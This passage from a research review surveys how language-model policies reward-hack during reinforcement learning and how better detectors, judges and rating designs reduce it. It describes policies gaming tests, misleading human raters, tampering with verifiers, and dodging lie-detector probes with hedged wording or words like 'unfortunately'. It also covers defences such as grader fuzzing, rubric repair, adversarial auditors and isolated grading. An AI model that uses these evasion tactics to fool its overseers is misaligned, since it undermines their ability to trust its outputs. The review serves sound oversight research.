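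Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging an answer, and whether the penalty grew with the detector's score. They summarised the result as the average penalty relative to the other rewards in the first 20 steps. Fewer runs were hacked when this ratio was higher (correlation −0.65), but probes also lost more of their ability to recognise the policy's exploits (a weaker correlation of −0.24, on a measure where lower means more evasion).

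Very heavy penalties could also ruin the policy. When the penalty was double the passing reward and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into worthless answers. Under such a penalty, an honest program that fails and is flagged can score several points below zero, while a worthless program that compiles and is not flagged still receives 0.5. Once the detector flags most of a group, the worthless answer has the highest reward and training reinforces it.

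A detector can also lose accuracy during training even when the policy never hacks. In one run with a deliberately oversensitive probe, the policy never took up the exploit, and the probe flagged about 60% of its honest answers at first and almost none by the end. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a stored set of exploits, it caught 48%, down from 89% before the run. If the exploit had appeared later in training, the probe would have been a much weaker deterrent than the absence of hacking suggested.

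Dropping flagged answers from the update, instead of penalising them, weakens the policy's incentive to evade detection. The probes then showed no decline from shifts in the policy's activations, although the policy still found exploits that the probe had missed from the outset. When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every true exploit, 4 of 10 runs were still hacked. Some answers replaced the test function but also solved the problem, so they didn't count as exploits and kept their reward. This reinforced replacing the tests, and no penalty discouraged it.

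### Easier problems

Raising the expected reward for honest attempts can reduce hacking even without a detector. Wong and colleagues replaced the coding problems with easier ones, which raised the initial solve rate from 20% to 49%. With no detector, 6 of 10 runs were hacked, compared with all 10 on the hard problems, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Runs with a probe or judge were also hacked less often on the easier problems.

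On these problems an exploit still earned more reward than an average honest attempt, so the condition doesn't explain why the policy stayed honest in four runs. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers provide a competing training signal. The exploit's advantage is also smaller on easier problems, as it was for the junk answers, so the policy may stop producing it before it becomes common. To check whether the easier problems had only delayed hacking, Wong and colleagues extended these runs from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no further hacking.

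They then combined several changes in the other two tasks: easier problems, a lower threshold for flagging answers, and either a more capable judge or the removal of flagged answers. In the medical task, where the original probe had left hacking unchanged, the combined changes cut it by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and lowered medical performance by 1.2 points. The lower threshold raised the probe's catch rate from 18% to 75% and its false alarms from 10% to 48%. Its overall accuracy fell from 62% to 61%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have kept the original threshold, which had not reduced hacking.

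In the biography task, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. About 32% of the facts stated by the policy trained with the improved judge were accurate, compared with 49% for a policy trained without the loophole and 11% for one trained with the loophole and no detector.

### When cost deters a policy

Stricter rating can deter a policy from using an exploit even if searching for exploits takes it no effort, because training compares the exploit's reward with the reward for an honest response on every prompt. This works only under certain conditions.

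1. Honest attempts succeed often enough on the prompts where the exploit is available. On a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, even a detector that is right 90% of the time needs a penalty of more than 1.2 times the passing reward. An average over easy and hard prompts can hide this.

2. The penalty is large enough to outweigh the exploit's advantage, and false alarms don't take as much from honest answers. Beyond that point, a heavier penalty mainly adds pressure to evade the detector.

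3. The detector's errors are random rather than systematic.

4. The detector's catch rate holds up as the policy changes. A developer can check this only by testing it during the run on the policy's current answers, with labels from some more reliable source.

5. The penalty covers behaviour closely related to the exploit. If an answer can tamper with the tests and keep its reward because its program happens to be correct, training continues to teach tampering.

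## Do better-equipped raters remove exploits or make them rarer?

In the experiments above, detectors directly lowered an answer's score. A developer can also use a detector, extra time or a written critique to help a person judge the answer, and then train on the person's judgment. To learn whether this removes an exploit, an experimenter has to train a policy on the improved judgments and see what it does. None of the experiments with human raters described here did this, although one group did it with simulated raters.

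### Raters misled by a trained policy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained two policies of about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems.

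Thirty-five people hired through a freelance site judged the arguments, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each argument. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted | All judgments that were wrong |
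|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The policies barely improved at the tasks. The raters put slightly more effort into checking the trained policy's programs, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. The trained policy's arguments contained fewer contradictions and supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so the raters relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

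The raters in the table did not influence the training, which used automatic stand-ins for human judgment. One of the reading policies trained on a reward model fitted to the judgments of people who had no time limit. Acceptance of its wrong answers still rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 23.5 for the policy trained on general chat preferences. The unlimited time gave no visible protection, though the two reward models also differed in other ways. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy got better at the task, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

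Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may be explained by major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the percentages in the table may reflect a badly flawed reward more than ordinary preference training.

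### Help for human raters

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Half the time, the raters also saw eight critiques written by a model. The critiques helped them find about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the same model, the share in which they found at least one flaw rose from 54% to 78%.

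The harder test used summaries that people had deliberately written with a well-hidden flaw. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they had both the text and the critiques, so even with help they missed more than half.

Suppose a misleading summary earns full reward if the rater misses its flaw and nothing otherwise. It then passes 73% of the time without critiques and 55% with them. On prompts where an honest summary passes between 55% and 73% of the time, critiques would make the honest summary earn more on average, but on harder prompts the misleading one would still earn more. Honest summaries would also lose some reward, because raters make mistaken objections. Between a quarter and a third of the raters' objections to the misleading summaries were invalid, with or without critiques, and raters with critiques made more objections.

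A model's critiques can also leave out problems that the same model can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as the models grew. A rater who relies on the critiques gets no help with the problems they leave out.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in answers written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did alone, even though those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT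 alone.

The critic also found problems in real training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique rated the answer much lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

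Longer critiques caught more bugs but also reported more bugs that weren't there. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best policy, because collecting ratings and training a policy separately for each setting was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better policies. They noted that this could be wrong, because a critic may remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own. A policy can learn to exploit consistent biases.

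A more recent experiment at Google DeepMind divided the work between people and a model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, collected verdicts on whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models were accurate. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of several people 80.6%, and a model with a search engine 87.7%. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave its most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

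Helping the people on those sentences raised it further, to 91.3%, but only with the right kind of help. Search results and quoted evidence worked best. People who also saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence followed the model too often when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. As the people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the more directive kinds of help made them perform worse.

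The gain came from the sentences the model was unsure about. On the other 1,638, the reported figures imply that the model was right about 92% of the time, which leaves roughly 125 wrong verdicts that no person reviewed. High confidence means the model gives the same verdict in most of its runs, so it would repeat these errors. A policy trained on the combined ratings could earn reward from any kind of false sentence that the model confidently accepts, however carefully people rate the rest.

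These studies of assistance all measured how people judge a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how a policy in training would respond.

### A lie detector that calls in an expert

Cundy and Gleave trained policies against better-equipped raters, which they simulated with a probability rule instead of using people. They built a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. Each prompt gives an AI assistant some facts and a question about them. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a glitch. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive reply says no.

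As described earlier, an expert labeller reviews any reply that the detector flags, and a cheaper labeller judges the rest. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

This falls below the 1 point for the truth once *t* exceeds one third. A developer who calculated the reward for the average lie would therefore expect a detector that catches half of all lies to produce an honest policy.

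The policies trained with GRPO behaved very differently:

| Lies the detector caught during labelling | Average reward of a lie | Lies among the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| 70% | −0.10 | over 85% |
| 95% | −0.85 | 8% |

At all three detection rates, the average lie is worth less than the truth. Lying dropped suddenly as detectors improved. With detectors that caught less than about 75% of lies, the policies lied in more than 85% of their answers, and most of these lies went undetected. Above that rate they lied much less often, and lying was consistently low once the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

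Even when lies earn less than the truth on average, the policy can switch to the lies that the detector misses. Suppose lies come in five equally common wordings, and the detector catches every lie except those in the fifth wording. It catches 80% of lies, and the average lie earns −0.4. But the fifth wording earns 2, twice as much as the truth, so training makes it more common. To deter every lie, the detector would have to catch each kind more than a third of the time.

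Cundy and Gleave illustrate this with a museum exhibit that falsely claims a company is meeting an environmental target. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's claims. The detector gives a plain yes a lie probability above 0.9999. It gave only 0.0006 to one trained policy's reply that the targets were part of a verified corporate strategy and needed no independent verification. The researchers also fooled the detector by hand. Adding words common in truthful replies, such as "unfortunately", to a false answer lowered its score to 0.07.

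Almost all the answers from the policy that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's threshold, but not far below it, and many still scored much higher than truthful answers do. A stricter threshold would have caught many of them but caused more false alarms.

### What kept some policies honest

Even with a detector that catches 95% of lies, an undetected lie earns more than the truth, so the honesty of those policies needs another explanation. Cundy and Gleave trained each policy on a reward model fitted to the labels, and the reward model could learn to reward undetected lies only from examples. It was fitted to about 58,500 pairs, each containing one lie. A detector that catches 70% of lies leaves about 17,550 undetected, and one that catches 90% leaves about 5,850. With fewer examples, in a dataset where most lies get a low score, the reward model is less able to tell undetected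 lies from detected ones.

Cundy and Gleave's results with a better reward model support this explanation. They trained it directly on the true reward of each reply, so it had more information than one fitted to choices between pairs. Policies trained with it generally lied more at a given detection rate, because it gave them a clearer signal about which lies would be rewarded. But Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy explains the whole effect, since lying rose much more steeply than the model's ability to recognise undetected lies.

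The KL penalty mattered most with the weaker detectors. When the detector caught about 68% of lies and the penalty coefficient was below 0.05, roughly 90% of the policies' answers were undetected lies. Raising the coefficient brought lying down towards zero. At a coefficient of 0.001, every answer followed the same template, opening with a cautious phrase about what initial reports suggested. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, the coefficient made much less difference.

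Cundy and Gleave also trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and these lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. DPO adjusts the policy to favour the chosen reply in each labelled pair. It is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns only from replies written in advance, not from ones the policy generates during training. A GRPO policy gets feedback on its own attempts, so it can discover wordings that work. The DPO policies lied more as the detector got weaker, but gradually, without the sudden jump seen with GRPO.

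DPO therefore limits the search for the exploit but does not remove it. In the training pairs, an undetected lie is still preferred to the truth about 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave recommend off-policy training where possible, but they also cite evidence that methods which learn from the policy's own samples generally produce better policies, so a developer who trains off-policy for this protection may get a worse policy.

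In a simplified setting with the same rewards, random spot checks would remove the exploit if an expert who never misses a lie reviewed more than a third of the answers. Every kind of lie would then earn less reward on average than the truth, because an answer's wording doesn't affect its chance of review. With 120,000 answers, the expert would have to review more than 40,000.

If lies are rare, a detector can lower the reward for lying with far fewer expert labels than random checks need. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. Finding the 300 lies and reviewing the flagged answers takes about 18,000 expert labels, and the average reward for a lie falls to −0.4. The same number of labels spread at random would cover only 15% of answers, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55. The detector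 keeps this advantage only as long as the policy's lies resemble those it was trained to catch.

Cundy and Gleave also tried saving the expert's time by marking down flagged answers without review. With detectors that caught 80% to 90% of lies, most policies were still honest. With stricter detectors, lying increased again. Strict detectors also flag many truthful answers, and they suggest that the low rewards for those answers give the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector.

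All of these experiments used one dataset and started from a model that already had honesty training. The dataset's lies also flatly contradict facts in the prompt, which should make them easy to detect from the model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their trained programming policy, and it did little better than guessing. This may be because a policy can write a wrong program without internally representing it as wrong, and a lie detector can't detect errors of that kind.

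### A stronger judge with the same checklist

When the judge is a model, a developer can test the effect of better rating more directly by replacing a weak judge with a strong one and repeating the training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question comes with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, and the judge marks which criteria the answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

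The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel that never influenced training. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were wrong.

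| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. By the end, most of the credit the policy was newly gaining was undeserved. Medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's scores rose together.

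The gap between the judges was wider during training than before it. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong one and between three and four times as many scientific ones. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The comparison is rough because Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong before training if a majority of the panel rejected it, but during training only if the whole panel did.

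Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, which also barely changed between subjects or stages of training. Over all the runs, 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, for example by naming one of two required symptoms. Another 35% went to points that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific point.

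The stronger judge therefore made every known kind of exploit rarer but removed none. At least 15% of new credits still went to answers that had not earned them. However, that share didn't grow during these runs, which suggests that the policy could still gain enough from real improvement to keep exploits from taking over. The categories are broad enough to hide a shift towards one trick within a category. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the models on the panel may miss some of the same errors as the judges.

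They also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled its answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to give those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. It followed the panel's scores closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the judge's reward was still rising.

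### When the checklist leaves something out

A wrong credit is a *failure of checking*, in which the judge accepts a response that doesn't meet the rubric. In a *failure of specification*, the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric rewards the wrong thing. Giving raters more time or better tools can reduce only failures of checking.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by asking the panel of three models to compare the original model's answers with those of the policy trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. Differences in judge capability can't explain this disagreement, because the judges were the same both times.

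On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Overall quality fell less after training with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. But even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons when the panel didn't see the rubric.

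The rubrics' contents are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. About 9% went to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem.

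The imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could go wrong. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, also gives 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain, so a higher HealthBench score can hide the same problem. The medical policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, but on the same questions, judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers.

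Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for facts the answer should mention and one for making no false claims. A long answer that mentions all nine facts but also makes several false claims scores 9 out of 10. A short, accurate answer that mentions six of the facts scores 7. A judge that never makes a mistake gives these same scores, so training against it still favours the answer with the false claims.

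## What would it take to remove an exploit from a rating process?

A judge that applies its checklist perfectly can still reward the wrong answer if the checklist is wrong, so removing an exploit may mean changing the rating method as well as the judge. From least to most thorough, developers can ban a pattern that the policy has already exploited, search the rater for flaws before training starts, or redesign the rating so that a whole class of exploits earns no reward, much as a memory-safe language prevents buffer overflows.

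### Banning one pattern

In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) recorded what happened each time they fixed a flaw in their reward. They used GRPO to train a model that proposes new crystals, with an automatic score instead of a rater. A crystal is stable if it can't release energy by breaking up into other materials, so the later scores compared its energy with that of known competing materials. If researchers know few competing materials, almost any crystal looks stable.

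| What the score rewarded | What the policy did | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that barely move when a simulation lets them settle | Proposed crystals that barely moved but had implausible energies | Score energy instead |
| Strong binding between atoms | Put fluorine in 91% of its crystals, up from 14%, though more stable competitors existed | Compare with known competitors |
| Being more stable than known competitors, without limit | Moved to lithium–oxygen crystals with few known competitors | Cap the score |
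| Capped stability, plus a term for geometry | Moved to other little-studied crystals containing oxygen or fluorine | Give no score if there are fewer than 12 known competitors |
| Stability, novelty and variety, with little-studied crystals unscored | Repacked pure elements into new arrangements | Give every single-element crystal the penalty score |

The fourth fix created the fifth exploit. An unscored crystal had no effect on the update and didn't count towards its group's average. In a group with unequal scores, some scored crystals always fall below the average and become less likely, but an unscored crystal never does. The policy therefore drifted towards unscored crystals, and their share of its output rose from 19% to 58%. Almost all the growth came from pure elements, such as a repacked form of magnesium that a standard benchmark counted as a new material.

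The fifth fix worked. Out of 1,000 generated crystals, it cut the number of single-element ones that passed as new, unique and stable from 242 to 2. The generator had produced 6 before reinforcement learning. In three runs with an earlier version of the reward, the number ranged from 2 to 15.

If a developer forbids the behaviour that scores best, an optimiser moves to the best-scoring behaviour that the ban doesn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, calls this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. The new behaviour is often similar to the forbidden one, because similar behaviours share whatever made it score well. For example, if a developer penalises invented citations, the policy may write that "several large studies" support a claim, without citing any.

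The crystal runs mostly fit this argument. The last three exploits all relied on short lists of known competitors, a weakness that survived each fix in some form. If the argument holds, we would expect a sixth exploit nearby, perhaps two-element crystals with few competitors. Prakash and colleagues had set an alarm in advance for any one family of such crystals exceeding 15, but the largest reached 11.

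The ban may have held because a crystal either contains only one element or doesn't, so no variant can evade the rule. Prose is harder to police, since a rule against one misleading phrase still allows many paraphrases. By then, the policy could also earn a good reward from real compounds, so another exploit would have raised its reward less. A longer run might still find one. In the simulated bans of Lyu and colleagues, where many exploits were already common, another exploit took over within 20 steps of when the first would have.

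Other developers have closed exploits with a single rule. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes using the benchmark's automatic verifier as a training reward. On some search tasks, the agent learned to produce outputs that overwhelmed the model judge inside the verifier, which then accepted wrong results. A general check on the style of the output stopped this in later experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes a policy that learned to fool a judge with empty answers. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty. A rule against empty answers takes one line of code but would not have caught the other 12%.

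### Searching for flaws before training

A developer who waits for the policy to exploit each flaw loses a training run every time. Security engineers often look for flaws in advance by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to see which ones it mishandles. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to programs that grade answers automatically.

Ray's fuzzer starts from tasks with known answers and generates particular kinds of wrong responses, such as a response that contains the right number but ends with a different number. A deliberately buggy grader and a stricter one score each response. Any wrong response that only the buggy grader accepts is a possible exploit and shows which check is missing.

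One buggy grader accepted the first number it found in a mathematics answer, and passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory final answers changed nothing, and tightening the numerical tolerance brought the count to zero. For tool calls, where the model writes a structured command, a grader that checked only for the required fields passed 437 of 500 wrong commands. Adding five more checks cut this to zero.

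These flaws were also easy to find by trial and error. In 94 of 100 trials, a search using only the buggy mathematics grader's verdicts found a rewarded wrong answer within two queries. A simple policy-gradient learner trained on that grader reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict grader would have passed only 17% of its answers.

Ray notes that the finding of zero false acceptances applies to the generated cases. The 120 wrong answers were not a random sample of everything a policy might write. Ray built them from fixed templates, planted the bugs, and wrote the strict grader, and didn't train a language model to see what it would find. Even with a random sample, accepting none of the 120 would still be compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 2.5%.

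Fuzzing needs answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, extended the search to rubrics for open-ended questions, using several language models in different roles:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but contains a deliberate defect. If the rubric only asks whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, for instance, the attacker can add that Paris is in Asia.
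2. The usual judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%.

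Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less exploitation, because a model judge ranked the answers and nobody counted exploits.

A repaired rubric can still favour an exploit, because the repair only has to make the bad answer fail one criterion. With five equally weighted criteria, that answer still scores 0.8, more than an honest answer that meets three. The stopping rule also misses flaws. If the attacker has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular flaw in each round, it will miss that flaw in all three rounds about half the time. And if the quality judge doesn't recognise a defect, no criterion for it is ever added to the rubric.

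In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker instead of prompting it. Their *Hacker* is a language model that learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. Their *Auditor* is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability *A* that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when *A* is low, so each learns as the other improves.

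The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's answers score high because they are good. To separate the two, Beigi and colleagues compared activations. In the original preference data, the activations for the preferred and rejected answers differ in a certain direction. A Hacker's answer counts as an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer but its activations differ from the rejected answer's in some other direction.

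Ordinary preference training then begins with a new policy, and the Auditor, now fixed, scales its reward:

adjusted reward = reward × *A*^γ

where γ sets how harsh the scaling is. With γ = 1, an exploit that the reward model scores at 6 and the Auditor rates at 0.1 earns 0.6, and an honest answer with a score of 4 and a rating of 0.9 earns 3.6. A new kind of exploit that scores 6 and gets a rating of 0.8 earns 4.8 and still wins. The formula also works as intended only for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small *A* raises it towards zero.

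| Llama-3.1-8B | Before preference training | After, without the Auditor | After, with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who wrongly disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Games the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The Auditor nearly undid the first two effects. It cut test gaming by about two thirds, but the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before training. When Beigi and colleagues instead retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor, gaming fell only to 32.3%. They expect a fixed Auditor to remain effective because it trained against a Hacker that was trying to evade it. That is plausible for exploits like the Hacker's, but it gives little reason to expect the same for exploits the Hacker never tried.

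### Checking answers by rule

For some tasks, a developer can remove persuasion from the rating altogether. In a rule-based check, the policy writes its final answer in a fixed form, and a program extracts it and compares it with the known solution. The wording around the answer, including any confident tone or invented reference, can't affect the score. Formal proof checking goes further, because a program verifies every step of the argument against the rules of logic.

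A rule-based check still rewards a lucky guess as highly as a sound derivation, and flaws in the step that extracts the answer can also be exploited. Program tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. In a small study by Ray, a grader that ran only visible tests and accepted printed output passed all 16 incorrect programs. A grader with hidden tests rejected all 16, but it would still pass a program that fails only on inputs outside those tests. Similarly, a proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a person has to make sure that the statement is the one they wanted.

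Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a rule can check. A developer can verify the dose in medical advice but not whether the advice suits a frightened patient.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

Many of the exploits described earlier depended on access to the grader's files or tests. Policies copied answers from those files, rewrote the test or replaced the function that ran it. A developer can remove this class of exploit by separating the policy from the grader. The policy works in one environment and submits its result. The developer then shuts off the policy's access and grades the submission in another environment with a fresh copy of the tests.

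A partial barrier can look more effective than it is. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a policy that can modify its verifier may try to tamper with it, fail, return to honest work and later succeed, most often when honest reward is scarce. A developer who saw only the early failures might conclude that the barrier was working.

Barriers are also useful when models write the grading code. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used agents to build 32,112 training tasks for models that operate a computer. One agent sets up the starting state and a correctly finished state. A second agent writes the reward function. It sees the task and both states, but not the first agent's scripts. Wang and colleagues found that without this barrier, the reward function tends to check whether the original construction steps were repeated instead of whether the task was completed. The two agents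 continue until the reward function distinguishes the two states. It may still accept other wrong results, so model votes and trial runs then filter the tasks. The barrier between the two agents doesn't by itself separate the grader from the policy in training.

Even a perfect barrier between a policy and its judge still lets the score through, and the policy can learn from the score. The policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments never saw their judge, but they learned from the rewards alone which junk outputs it accepted.

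### Rating an action the policy didn't take

An agent may be able to interfere with feedback, for example by editing the file that stores a person's ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) presents a method, *decoupled approval*, that removes the reward for interfering by separating the action the agent takes from the action the person rates.

Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating in the file. In ordinary training, the person rates the action the agent took. The file then shows 10 for tampering and 1 for honesty, so the agent learns to tamper.

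With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently. It carries out one, and a person rates the other. If the agent carries out the tampering, the file records 11 when the rated action is honest and 10 when it is tampering. If the agent carries out the honest action, the file records 1 or 0, respectively. In both cases the honest action scores one point more. Training updates only the rated action, so the extra 10 points raise the average score without favoring either action, and the agent learns to act honestly.

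The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating. If the agent could edit the file so that only ratings of tampering rose, the method would fail. The proof also covers only small problems in which the agent learns a separate value for every situation, but a neural network agent performed well without tampering in a simulated 3D environment.

Decoupled approval doesn't help with persuasive answers in ordinary preference training. The answer that misleads the person is the one they are rating, so the developer can't separate the interference from the answer.

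### Rewarding one step at a time

Some exploits take several steps. Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. Its programs pass thorough tests 40% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the reward that follows, so writing trivial tests earns an average reward of 1.0 and writing thorough ones earns 0.4.

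*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains an agent to optimise each step only for that step's own reward, so later rewards don't reinforce earlier steps. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, an overseer adds a score for how much each step seems to help the rest of the task. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial tests 0.1, the agent learns to write thorough tests, even though trivial ones would make the next step easier.

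Under the method in *MONA*, the agent has no incentive to set up an advantage that the overseer doesn't understand, because the step that sets it up gets no reward from later steps. The agent can still fool the overseer within a single step, for instance with tests that look thorough but check nothing. *MONA* presents this as trading multi-step exploits for single-step ones, which are easier to deal with. Preference training on single answers has only one step, so the method changes nothing there.

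### What each approach costs

| | Exploits covered | Useful behaviour lost | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a pattern | One pattern that somebody noticed | Little, if the pattern has no honest use | Inspecting the policy's answers after every fix |
| Search before training | Flaws that the search can produce | Sound answers that a stricter check rejects | A trusted way to tell good answers from bad |
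| Redesign the rating | A class, such as tampering or multi-step exploits | Whatever doesn't fit the design | New environments, formal specifications or more feedback |

In the crystal study, Prakash and colleagues also tried a wider ban that penalised every crystal with fewer than 12 known competitors, not just pure elements. Under the wide ban, 33.6% of output passed as new and stable, compared with 45.5% under the narrow one. But 23.5% of the successes under the narrow ban, and only 3.6% under the wide one, had so few known competitors that nobody could confirm they were stable. Without those, the narrow ban yields about 870 successes out of 2,500 and the wide ban about 810, so most of the apparent loss in usefulness consisted of doubtful successes.

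A stricter checker can have a similar drawback. When Ray compared two existing mathematics graders, the looser one accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and the stricter one accepted none. The stricter grader could read only 76 of the 100 responses, while the looser one could read 90. The stricter grader rejected none of the 40 correct answers, but a policy that writes sound answers in an unusual format might lose reward with it.

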